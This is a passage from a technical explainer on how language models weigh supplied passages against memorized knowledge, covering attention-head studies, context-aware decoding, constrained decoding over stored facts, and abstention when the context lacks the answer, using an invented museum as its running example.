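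*HeadMem* (2026) tested how much models rely on such heads by switching off 16 of the 1,024 in a Llama model. The model's score on a long-context lookup test fell from 82.5 to 54.4. In Qwen2.5, switching off 16 heads lowered the score from 71.5 to 44.1, while switching off random sets gave a median score of 64.2. The test was small, with 20 long documents for Llama, but the effect was large. The heads found evidence by matching tokens from the question, and they missed evidence that shared none. For example, they would have little to match if a question asked about the "Orvale Harbour Museum" and the passage mentioned only "the old customs house".

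#### Separate circuits

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) compared the components that drive copying with those that drive recall in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*. They made a model copy by altering a passage to place Seattle's Space Needle in New York, and made it recall by replacing "Seattle" with a dash. They then overwrote individual components' outputs with those from a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much the probability of the answer dropped.

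In three models with up to 8 billion parameters, overwriting about ten attention heads reduced the copied answer's average probability to below 5%. Recall depended on more than 30 heads, and on MLP layers in all three models. The two sets of components overlapped little. However, one late MLP layer in Llama-3-8B mattered a great deal for copying, so copying did not always depend on attention heads alone.

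Basu and colleagues also found that the heads that locate an answer in the passage still attended strongly to that answer when the model responded from memory. A model can therefore locate the right text and still give a different answer. When the researchers added the text these heads had located to the prompt as a hint, accuracy improved by up to 9%.

#### Switching between the two

Other researchers have tried to make a model switch from one source of answers to the other. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, wrote pairs of sentences containing the same wrong answer. For example, Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one sentence says it is in the Americas. The other sentence mentions the Americas only as a source of heirloom seeds. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's average internal states for the two kinds of sentence, and used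 it as a direction to add to or subtract from the residual stream.

Subtracting three times this direction made models copy an answer they would otherwise have ignored. It worked from several positions in the prompt and barely affected the output's fluency. Restoring the memorized answer took 30 times the direction, worked only at the wrong answer's position in the passage, and made the output less fluent. This larger change shifted attention away from the wrong answer and towards the subject of the question.

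Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying clearly takes a smaller intervention, but it did not succeed more often. In Gemma 2 2B, on one set of questions, the small intervention induced copying in at most 34% of cases, while the large one restored recall in up to 66%. The models also had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and they were already instructed to copy an answer if the text contained one and never to reply "don't know".

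*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) located the choice between context and prior knowledge more narrowly, in a single direction within one layer. Moving a model's internal state along this direction changed which of the two it followed. The researchers found the direction in a fine-tuned model, but it also worked in the base and chat versions of the same family.

These results explain why supplied text usually has a strong effect and why it can still fail to change the answer, but they do not yet predict which will happen for a given question. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), the text of a keynote lecture, says that how and when language models use or ignore context is "still poorly understood".

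### Context-aware decoding

One can also strengthen the passage's influence without changing the model's internals. In *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023), Shi, Han and colleagues gave the open model LLaMA a document stating that Argentina had won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many times Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which had been correct before the 2022 tournament.

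Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the passage and once without, and combines the logits:

> adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary decoding, and a larger α gives the passage more influence. For the museum, with α = 1:

| Token | Logit with passage | Logit without passage | Adjusted logit |
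|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 3.0 − 0.5 = 5.5 |
| "1992" | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 2.5 |

The gap between the two tokens grows from 0.5 to 3.0, and the probability of "1987" rises from about 62% to 95%. The method favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. Unlike constrained decoding, it doesn't block any token, so "1992" keeps a 5% chance.

Shi and colleagues tested context-aware decoding on NQ-Swap, a question set that replaces the answer in each passage with a different name. An answer that follows the passage is therefore usually false, which makes it easy to see whether a model used the passage. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. With the original passages, its accuracy rose from 23.8% to 34.0%. But FLAN-T5 11B, which already reached 85.5% on the original passages, fell to 82.5%.

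Lee and colleagues found a similar loss when they repeated the comparison on six newer chat models. Context-aware decoding raised the average score by 7.8 points on passages that contradicted the models' training but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. On the ordinary passages, models using the method got wrong 7.1% of the questions they had answered correctly without it.

The subtraction causes this because an answer the model already knows has a high logit with or without the passage, so it gets no boost. Suppose that "1987" has a logit of 4.0 in both cases, while "not", as the start of "not stated", has 3.0 with the passage and 0 without. Ordinary decoding gives "1987" a probability of 73%. With α = 1, the adjusted logits are 4.0 and 6.0, and its probability drops to 12%. In a real case from Lee and colleagues, the passage listed American Olympic hockey victories in 1960 and 1980.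 Llama-3.1-8B had correctly answered "1960", but with context-aware decoding it replied "not provided".

Lee and colleagues' method compares the full prompt with two altered versions, one with the instruction reversed and one with an unrelated passage. Each altered version changes only one part of the prompt, so the researchers can amplify the instruction's effect more than the passage's. Scores rose by 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 points on ordinary ones, but the method made 3.7% of previously correct answers wrong. It took about three times as long as ordinary decoding.

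Both methods need the probabilities of all candidate tokens, so most users of commercial chatbots can't use them. They also make a model follow a false passage more closely, so Lee and colleagues advise checking passages from sources that the system's operator doesn't control.

### How large are the gains in practice?

The FACTS suite, from Google researchers, gives closed-book and open-book scores for the same commercial models. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests, which cover closed-book questions, questions with a search tool, long answers based on a supplied document, and questions about images.

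The closed-book test has 2,104 questions on facts that appear in Wikipedia. The search test has 1,884, many of which require several facts, such as adding the birth years of three boxers. The next table shows results as shares of all questions in each test. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published rates of correct answers and abstentions, and the closed-book ones may include a few replies that the grader could not classify.

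| Model | Closed-book: correct | Closed-book: wrong | With search: correct | With search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 22.2% | 83.8% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 34.9% | 63.9% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 31.0% | 77.7% | 13.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 55.5% | 73.2% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 16.4% | 67.9% | 9.6% |

All five models gave fewer wrong answers with search. Claude 4.5 Opus made the most errors in the closed-book test but had one of the lowest error rates with search. Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct about equally often in both tests, but it was wrong much less often with search because it abstained more.

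However, these differences do not measure the effect of search, because the two tests use different questions, filtered in different ways. The researchers kept a closed-book question only if five open models had all failed to answer it, and a search question only if Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed without search. During development, they tested Gemini models of the time on one group of search questions with and without search. The models answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it, a much smaller gain than most of the gaps in the table. Those models were older, and the questions required two steps, so a search for the obvious words would often have missed the answer.

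The top scores rose only slightly over the following months. By March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led both tests, with 78.9% closed-book and 85.6% with search, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

The document test shows most directly that putting a text in the prompt does not guarantee an answer based on it. Each prompt contains a text of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use nothing else. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed on 74.2% of prompts. Gemini 3 Pro did better than it both closed-book and with search but passed on only 69.0% here, so recalling more facts evidently does not make a model keep more closely to a document.

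### Training a model to keep to the context

Chat training already makes models rely on supplied text, and further training might make them rely on it more. The difficulty is finding a suitable reward. A reward for matching a reference answer doesn't measure whether the supplied text supports the rest of what the model wrote.

Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, added a second signal from inside the model. They measured the size of selected attention heads' outputs while the model processed an answer, and trained a small network, the critic, to turn these measurements into a risk score between 0 and 1. The training examples were pairs of true and false answers from TruthfulQA, the test built on common misconceptions. The reward was then:

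> reward = overlap with the reference answer − 0.08 × risk score

Three trained components shared this reward. One rewrote the question, one selected passages, and one wrote the answer. The researchers tested the system on questions from RAGTruth, a collection of questions, passages and answers in which annotators had marked unsupported claims. A judge model decided whether each new answer contained any claim the supplied passages did not support. The table gives the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

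| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama3-8B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages, fine-tuned on the task | 76.4% | 74.6% | 73.8% |
| Passages, no extra training | 51.3% | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| Passages, fine-tuned on the task | 53.1% | 51.6% | 52.4% |
| Passages, best earlier method | 32.0% | 30.3% | 31.0% |
| Passages, trained with the critic | 21.2% | 24.7% | 27.7% |

The two fine-tuned rows give the fairest estimate of the passages' own effect. Between them, Qwen3-8B's share of unsupported answers fell from 76.4% to 53.1%. False answers may have fallen by less or more than this, because the judge counted true answers as unsupported if they were missing from the passages, which the closed-book model never saw. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task gave no improvement over plain RAG, but training with the critic cut Qwen3-8B's rate of unsupported answers to 21.2%, or 21.1% when measured by a second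 judge model.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the critic. The best earlier method also trained several components together, but its reward was based only on overlap, so the further drop of 3 to 11 points suggests that the critic contributed. When Jia and colleagues removed the critic from their own system, answer quality fell, but they did not measure the effect on unsupported claims.

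The critic also learned from answers that were true or false about the world, rather than supported or unsupported by a passage. It gave a false answer a higher risk score than a true one about 76% of the time. In one published example, the question was why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia had died, and the selected passages did not give a cause. The model answered "not mentioned". The reference answer was "stroke", so the reply counted as wrong, and the critic gave it a high risk score. But the reply was faithful to the passages, and a reward that penalizes such replies trains a model to guess when a passage lacks the answer.

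The choice of training examples can cause similar problems. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models on mixtures of answerable questions, whose passages contained the answer, and unanswerable ones, whose passages did not. Adding answerable questions made the models answer without support more often, while adding unanswerable ones made them abstain even when the passage was sufficient. If the two kinds of question came from different datasets, a model could learn to tell the datasets apart instead of checking whether the passage contained the answer.

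## What do structured sources and constrained output add?

Prompts, training and context-aware decoding make supported answers more likely, but the model can still produce any token, so it can still name an architect who appears in no source. Structured sources and constrained output can make some unsupported answers impossible. How many they rule out depends on whether a developer applies structure to the evidence, the form of the answer, the lookup or the tokens.

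| Kind of structure | In the museum example | What it rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured evidence | The prompt gives the passage as a table, triples or numbered sentences | Nothing | The model invents an architect |
| Output form | The reply has fields for an answer and a supporting quotation, and allows "not stated" | A missing or misplaced field | The model invents both the architect and the quotation |
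| Database query | Software looks up the museum's architect | A returned value that is not in the database | The query asks for the wrong thing, or the model ignores an empty result |
| Constrained decoding over stored facts | The model can write only facts that are in the database | An invented fact in the constrained part of the output | The model writes a stored fact that doesn't answer the question |

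### Structured evidence and output fields

As triples, the passage about the invented Orvale Harbour Museum looks like this:

- (Orvale Harbour Museum, opened in, 1987)
- (Orvale Harbour Museum, housed in, a former customs house)
- (Orvale Harbour Museum, number of objects, 4,200)

A person or a program can easily see that no triple names an architect. But nothing stops the model from naming Henrik Vaal.

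Putting triples in the prompt does not reliably help. In *GRAD*, Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested an existing method of doing this on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. On one set of short Wikipedia questions, the share of answers given that were wrong or unverifiable fell by only about two percentage points. On another set, the share of truthful answers fell in all three models, by 5 to 27 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the format or a poor choice of triples caused these results.

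An output form, or schema, specifies the fields of a reply, usually in JSON, a common text format for records. For example, a developer might require a "quotation" field and an "answer" field. If both accept any text, the schema guarantees only that the fields exist. The model can still fill the "quotation" field with a sentence that is not in the passage, although a program can check for this afterwards by searching the passage.

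A badly designed schema can force the model to make up an answer. If the field for the opening year accepts only a whole number, the model has to give a year for the Lisbon branch, even though that branch doesn't exist. To avoid this, the field must also accept "not stated".

Field names matter too, because the model generates each value after the name of its field. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, changed only one field name, from "steps" to a sentence asking for step-by-step reasoning. On grade-school math problems, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 81.3% to 89.1%, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 60.5% to 48.5%. By the same logic, putting the quotation before the answer should let the quotation influence the answer, but Le did not test this.

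### Querying a database

A model can also write a query for software to run. To find the museum's opening year, it might write:

```
SELECT opened FROM museums WHERE name = 'Orvale Harbour Museum'
```

The result, 1987, comes from the database, not from the model's parameters. If the database lists no architect, a query for one returns no value. Software can also combine, count and rank records, which language models do less reliably.

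In their survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give three possible explanations for an empty result: "nothing" is the correct answer, the query misrepresents the question, or the database is incomplete. For example, a query about the Lisbon branch returns nothing because there is no such branch, one for the "Orvale Harbor Museum" because of the spelling, and one about the architect because nobody recorded the name.

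Some systems revise a query that returns nothing. This can correct a misspelling, but a system that keeps revising until it gets a result may answer a different question. If the model writes the final reply, it can also replace an empty result with a guess. A developer can prevent this by having ordinary software write "The database has no entry for this".

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break a stated rule. If the rule is that the output must be a stored fact, the procedure is as follows:

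1. Write each stored fact as text and split it into tokens.
2. Merge facts that start with the same tokens into a tree. All facts about the Orvale museum share a trunk, which divides where their relations differ. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete fact.
3. Find the place in the tree that matches the text generated so far. Set the mask *m*(*t*) to 1 for every token *t* that continues a branch from there, and to 0 for every other token.
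4. Multiply each token's probability *p*(*t*) by its mask, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Choose a token, move along its branch, and repeat from step 3 until the fact is complete.

Step 4 gives each token a new probability *p*′(*t*), where the sum in the denominator covers every token *u* in the vocabulary:

> *p*′(*t*) = *m*(*t*)*p*(*t*) / Σ *m*(*u*)*p*(*u*)

*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about the film director Danny Boyle. After "Danny Boyle", the model's most likely next token was "born", but no stored fact continued that way, so the mask removed it. That left "date", as in "date of birth", and "given", as in "given name". The model generated "date", and further masking led it to the correct date, 20 October 1956. Without masking, it had produced a wrong date.

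#### Why the model must be able to abstain

Suppose a user asks who designed the museum building, and the model must choose one of the three stored values. For simplicity, we treat each possible answer as a single token.

| Answer | Original probability | Only stored values permitted | "Not stated" also permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henrik Vaal | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| Not stated | 40% | 0% | 89% |
| A former customs house | 3% | 60% | 7% |
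| 1987 | 1% | 20% | 2% |
| 4,200 | 1% | 20% | 2% |

The mask rules out "Henrik Vaal" as an answer in both cases. But if it permits only stored values, every possible answer is wrong, and the most likely one names a former customs house as the building's designer. The system also needs to permit "not stated" as a continuation so that the model can abstain.

A model that is allowed to abstain may still answer instead. If "not stated" had started with a probability of 1% instead of 40%, it would have ended with only 17%, and "a former customs house" would still have been the most likely answer.

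#### Why a correct branch can lose

Answers with several tokens create another problem, because the mask works one token at a time. Suppose the database contains two architects, Henrik Lund and Maria Vaal, and the right answer is Maria Vaal. The model gives "Henrik" a probability of 60% and "Maria" 40%. After "Henrik", it gives "Lund" only 1%, while after "Maria" it gives "Vaal" 90%. Without a mask, the probability of the full name is therefore 0.6% for Henrik Lund and 36% for Maria Vaal.

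The mask permits both first names, so "Henrik" keeps its 60% probability. It permits only "Lund" after "Henrik", so the probability of that surname rises from 1% to 100%. Henrik Lund therefore has a 60% chance and Maria Vaal 40%, although Maria Vaal was 60 times as likely as Henrik Lund without the mask.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial answers and comparing their total probabilities. If it uses the model's original probabilities, it will rank Maria Vaal first. Pozzi and colleagues kept three partial answers at a time.

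### ReFactX: 800 million permitted facts

Pozzi and colleagues built a tree of more than 800 million facts from Wikidata, the public knowledge graph. A model using ReFactX reasons in ordinary text until it writes the command "Fact:". The mask then applies until the model has written one complete stored fact, and then ordinary generation resumes. Pozzi and colleagues prompt the model to base its answer on the facts it has found, and to reply "I don't know" if those facts don't support one.

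The tree takes up 95 gigabytes, and using it added only 1.3% to the time a small model took to generate 4,000 tokens. It also blocks facts the model has already written, because models in early tests tended to repeat themselves.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same models and prompt with the mask switched off, so the models generated "facts" from parametric knowledge. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B as shares of all questions, calculated from the published precision and accuracy. A judge model graded the answers. "None" covers abstentions and replies that reached the length limit.

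| Question set | Without the mask: correct / wrong / none | With ReFactX: correct / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 56.5% / 35.5% / 8.0% | 81.0% / 5.5% / 13.5% |
| Mintaka | 82.0% / 16.0% / 2.0% | 56.0% / 5.0% / 39.0% |
| WebQSP | 80.5% / 17.5% / 2.0% | 63.5% / 11.0% / 25.5% |
| Private bank data | 18.3% / 61.2% / 20.5% | 42.8% / 42.8% / 14.4% |

ReFactX reduced wrong answers on all four sets. It worked best on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions often combine two facts and come partly from Wikidata itself, so the tree was likely to contain the facts needed to answer them. On Mintaka and WebQSP, where the model could recall most of the answers, ReFactX lost more than two correct answers for every wrong one it avoided.

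Some of this loss comes from the order of the tokens. A stored fact might read (Slumdog Millionaire, director, Danny Boyle), so a model asked to list Boyle's films has to generate each title before it reaches his name. Counting is also hard, because the model has to list every relevant fact and detect when the list is complete. On the bank data, the two largest models answered fewer than 10% of counting questions correctly. Pozzi and colleagues suggest database queries for these questions.

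The bank set had 278 questions about an anonymized graph of company relationships, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. ReFactX more than doubled the share of correct answers, but half of the answers it gave were still wrong. Every fact the model wrote under the mask was in the database, so it must have chosen the wrong facts, combined them badly or gone beyond them.

### Graph-constrained reasoning

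Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) applied the mask to chains of facts instead of single ones, in a method called graph-constrained reasoning. The question about the director of *Slumdog Millionaire* needs a path with two links, from the film to Danny Boyle and from Boyle to a date. The method has four steps:

1. Identify the people, places or things that the question names.
2. Collect every path of up to two links that starts from them in the knowledge graph, and build a tree from these paths.
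3. Have a small model, fine-tuned for the task, generate several paths under the mask and suggest an answer for each.
4. Give the paths and suggested answers to a more powerful general model, which writes the final answer.

The mask applies only to the paths, so both models can still write any answer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the paths and GPT-4o-mini for the final step, the system gave at least one correct answer to 92.2% of the WebQSP questions. Many of these questions have several correct answers, and the system's F1 score, which also penalizes missing and extra answers, was 74.1%.

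Luo and colleagues removed the mask to see what it contributed. On ComplexWebQuestions, a harder set, accuracy hardly changed. But among the questions the system answered correctly, the share with a path that existed in the graph fell from 100% to 48.1%. On WebQSP, both measures fell.

On the harder set, the system without the mask often reached a right answer through a path that was not in the graph. It may have recalled the answer and made up the reasoning, or used a true fact that the graph lacked. The mask made the reasoning traceable to stored facts, which helps anyone auditing it, but it barely affected whether the answer was right.

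A valid fact may not answer the question. If a user asks who designed the museum building, the path from the museum to "a former customs house" is in the graph but doesn't include the architect. Luo and colleagues report one such failure. With the mask on, both right and wrong answers come with genuine paths, so a genuine path is not evidence that the answer is correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues also treat a path's presence in the graph and its fit to the question as separate requirements.

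### Do format constraints make answers worse?

Several studies have found that models reason worse when they must write in a strict format. Two papers from 2026 disagree about the cause. Both use mainly math and logic problems, so they don't measure unsupported answers directly, but they are relevant to any system that requires answers in fixed fields.

In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (March 2026), Reddy, Walker and colleagues blame the mask. They measure the total probability the model gives to the permitted tokens, which is the denominator in the renormalization formula. This total was 5% in the museum example when only stored values were permitted. The lower it is, the more the mask distorts the model's original distribution. With JSON, the total is often low at the very start, because the format requires a brace where the model would naturally begin with a word.

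To fix this, they let the model write an unconstrained draft first, then convert it to the required format under the mask. Having the draft in the context makes the permitted tokens much more likely. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems.

| Model size | Ordinary prompt, no mask | Prompt describes the format, no mask | Same prompt, with mask | Draft first, then mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
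| 1 billion | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| 7 billion | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| 14 billion | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

Describing the format in the prompt lowered scores by at most about five points, while adding the mask lowered them much more. Writing a draft first recovered part of the loss and scored higher than ordinary constrained decoding in all 24 combinations of model and test. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it took about 13% longer.

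The second step mostly copies the draft, including its mistakes. In the four models Reddy and colleagues examined, the final answer was correct 73% to 84% of the time when the draft was correct, but at most 3.3% of the time when it was wrong. If a draft names Henrik Vaal as the architect, the second step will probably produce a well-formed record that names him too.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Constrained Decoding*, published in October. They prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the mask permits that answer and the prompt, required format and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides the answer's original probability by the share of probability on permitted tokens at each step. These shares are never above 1, so the result can't be lower than the original.

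They also tested the claim on ten open models. One task was to join the last letters of four names. The model reasoned freely, and a second model then extracted the answer with or without a mask that permitted only four letters. The mask raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 62.9% to 68.7% for Qwen3.5-2B. Across the experiments, ruling out impossible answers helped more consistently than enforcing the format alone.

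The two sets of results are mostly compatible. Reddy and colleagues kept the prompt the same when they added the mask but scored the unmasked replies only on the answer, so the unmasked models could reason in ordinary prose while the masked models had to reason inside JSON. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues held the reasoning fixed and counted an answer as correct only if it was in the required format. They also found that reasoning inside JSON was often worse than reasoning freely.

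Reddy and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 63.2% to 51.2% even when they let a small reasoning model think freely and applied the mask only to its answer. This result seems harder to reconcile with the proof, but the proof doesn't cover this comparison because the unmasked answers again did not have to follow the format.

The proof also guarantees less than it may seem to, because the mask can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the correct one. In the example of the two architects, the mask raises the probability of the correct answer, Maria Vaal, from 36% to 40%, as the theorem requires, but it raises the probability of Henrik Lund, a wrong answer, from 0.6% to 60%. The mask removes invented names such as "Henrik Vaal" but moves most of their probability to Henrik Lund.

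For question answering, the most important condition is that the mask permits the correct answer. When the passage doesn't name the architect, the correct answer is "not stated", and a mask that excludes it makes a correct reply impossible. Both papers support letting the model reason freely and constraining only the final record.

### GRAD: biasing generation without forbidding tokens

Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues propose a softer method, which raises the scores of some tokens but blocks none. They first run the model over a small set of example questions and answers, about 100 in the main tests. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, they add the model's logit for the second token to a running total for that pair. When the model later generates an answer, GRAD looks up the totals for tokens that followed the latest token in the examples. It scales them and adds them to the model's own logits:

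> final logit = model's logit + α × scaled total from the examples

The scaling is meant to bring the totals to the same size as the model's logits. The published formula has the ratio upside down, which appears to be a misprint.

In the earlier example of the museum's opening year, the passage gave "1987" a probability of 62%. If GRAD added 1.0 to the logit for "1987", its probability would rise to 82%, leaving 18% for "1992". Because GRAD doesn't rule out any output, the model can always abstain, but it can also still invent an answer.

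On short questions from Wikipedia, GRAD reduced the share of the models' answers that were wrong or unverifiable from 79.1% to 70.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, and from 70.3% to 67.3% for Qwen2.5-3B. Llama's correct answers rose from 20.5% to 27.4% of all questions. Even with GRAD, more than two-thirds of each model's answers were wrong or unverifiable.

GRAD is limited because its totals depend only on the latest token. It records which words tend to follow one another, but not which facts belong to which subject. After "in", for example, it favours the same years whichever museum the question is about.

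### Incomplete records, wrong entities and wrong relations

Constraints work best when the record defines what is correct. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) studied model-written code that sends requests to online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification of the addresses and parameters it accepts. The researchers converted these specifications into masks, which eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and parameters. On 395 artificial tasks, the share of fully correct requests more than doubled on average. The remaining errors were legal requests that did the wrong thing.

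A database of facts can be wrong. If the museum's record gave the opening year as 1978 by mistake, the mask would prevent a model limited to stored values from answering "1987", even if the model had learned the right year in training.

Missing records cause a different problem. ReFactX's prompt allows the model to assume that an event did not happen if it finds no proof that it did. This is reasonable for a complete register, but Wikidata is incomplete, so a missing entry for the Lisbon branch doesn't prove that there is no such branch.

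Records also go out of date. ReFactX used a copy of Wikidata from December 2024 and left out qualifiers, the notes that can record when a fact was true. Liu, Chen and colleagues give the example of a facility that changes operator, so questions about its current and past operators need different answers. If the records have no dates, constrained output allows either operator as an answer to both questions.

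The system must also match the question to the right entity. Many people and places share a name, so Pozzi and colleagues added descriptions to ambiguous labels, as in "Jane Hajduk (American actress)". Graph-constrained reasoning depends even more on this match, because it builds its tree around the entities named in the question. If it selects the wrong harbour museum, every permitted path will start there, and the answer may be true of that museum but not of the one in the question.

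Even with the right entity, the system can choose the wrong relation. Suppose a user asks when the Orvale museum's building was constructed. The only year in the record is 1987, when the museum opened in a former customs house. A query for the opening year would run without error, and a mask would permit "1987", but the answer would be wrong. Mistakes in interpreting questions are common. Liu, Chen and colleagues report that in tests of ChatKBQA, a system that translates questions into database queries, errors in the query's logical structure were the largest category.

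## What does a model do when the supplied text lacks the answer?

A developer can give a model a passage and permit it to abstain, but a model that replies in free text may answer anyway. The passage about the invented Orvale Harbour Museum contains only an opening year, a former customs house and a count of 4,200 objects. When a user asks about the architect or the Lisbon branch, the model has three options:

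| Response | Who designed the building? | When did its Lisbon branch open? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The passage does not name the architect. | The passage mentions no Lisbon branch. |
| Fill the gap from training | Henrik Vaal designed it. | It opened in 2004. |
| Invent from nearby words | The customs service designed it. | It opened in 1987. |

A wrong answer taken from the supplied passage is harder to detect than one from the model's training, because a reader who searches the passage for the answer, such as "1987", will find it there.

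*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a well-known test built around this third kind of answer. Paid workers wrote 53,775 questions whose answers were not in the accompanying paragraphs. Each paragraph had to contain a decoy, something of the right type to be the answer. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 whaling treaty without naming it, then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and the decoy is the 1940 act. About half of the wrong answers to these questions, from both software and people, matched the decoy exactly. The best system of the time scored 66.3 out of 100 on the whole test, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained.

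Such a test is too easy without decoys. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) tested a scorer that only counts how many of a question's words appear in the paragraph. It ranked answerable questions above unrelated ones in 99.3% of pairs, but above the unanswerable questions written by SQuAD's workers in only 57.3%, where chance is 50%.

### Sufficient context

Retrieval systems look for passages on the right topic, but these may not contain the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining the meaning and causes of a 404 error is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

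*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, even if that answer is false. If the museum passage gave the wrong opening year, it would still be sufficient for the question about the opening. A system can therefore judge sufficiency without knowing the right answer. The context must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to show which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas, but it would be if the text added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

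To label examples at scale, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. They asked it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, answer them, and then give a verdict. Its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases, compared with 81% for searching the context for the known correct answer.

The next table shows how five models answered the same 115 questions, of which 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not. "Wrong" means the answer disagreed with the reference answer, whether or not the passage supports it.

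| Model | Sufficient: correct / wrong / abstained | Insufficient: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 14.3% / 1.6% | 9.6% / 40.4% / 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 12.7% / 4.8% | 23.1% / 15.4% / 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 3.2% / 11.1% | 9.6% / 36.5% / 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% / 17.5% / 4.8% | 7.7% / 19.2% / 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 25.4% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 34.6% / 55.8% |

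When the context was insufficient, every model abstained at least half the time but still answered 15% to 40% of the questions incorrectly. False abstentions, in the left-hand column, were much rarer. A single question changes the right-hand figures by about two points, so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

On larger question sets, the leading models answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the context was insufficient. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, where a guess has an even chance of being right. In others, the model supplied a missing fact from its training. For instance, one context listed the actresses in a film but not the television role the question asked about.

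#### Can a passage make a model bolder?

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context raises a model's confidence. A passage also supplies plausible wrong answers, such as dates and names of the right type.

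Much of the retrieved text contained the answer, so the fall in abstention is not a fault in itself. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, and the context was sufficient for 77.4% of those questions. The rate of wrong answers is better evidence of a fault. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. But the second figure covers only the questions for which the context was insufficient. Those may be harder than the rest, so the passages themselves may account for only part of the increase.

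#### Selective answering

A system could simply abstain whenever the context is insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine sufficiency with the model's own confidence:

1. The model answers the question and estimates the probability that it is right. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and ask the model several times whether each is correct.
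2. A separate 24-billion-parameter model labels the context as sufficient (1) or insufficient (0).
3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model fitted to past answers, turns the two numbers into an estimated risk of a wrong answer.
4. The system releases the answer if the risk is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains.

In a medical setting, the developer can set a strict threshold and accept more abstentions. Joren and colleagues compared the method with confidence alone at equal coverage (the share of questions answered). On HotpotQA, whose questions often combine facts from several passages, the accuracy of the answers given rose by more than 10 points for Gemma at strict thresholds, and by more than 5 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of questions. Because coverage was equal, the method produced more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. On MuSiQue,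 where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency label had no weight in the regression and accuracy did not improve.

### RefusalBench: six ways a text can fail

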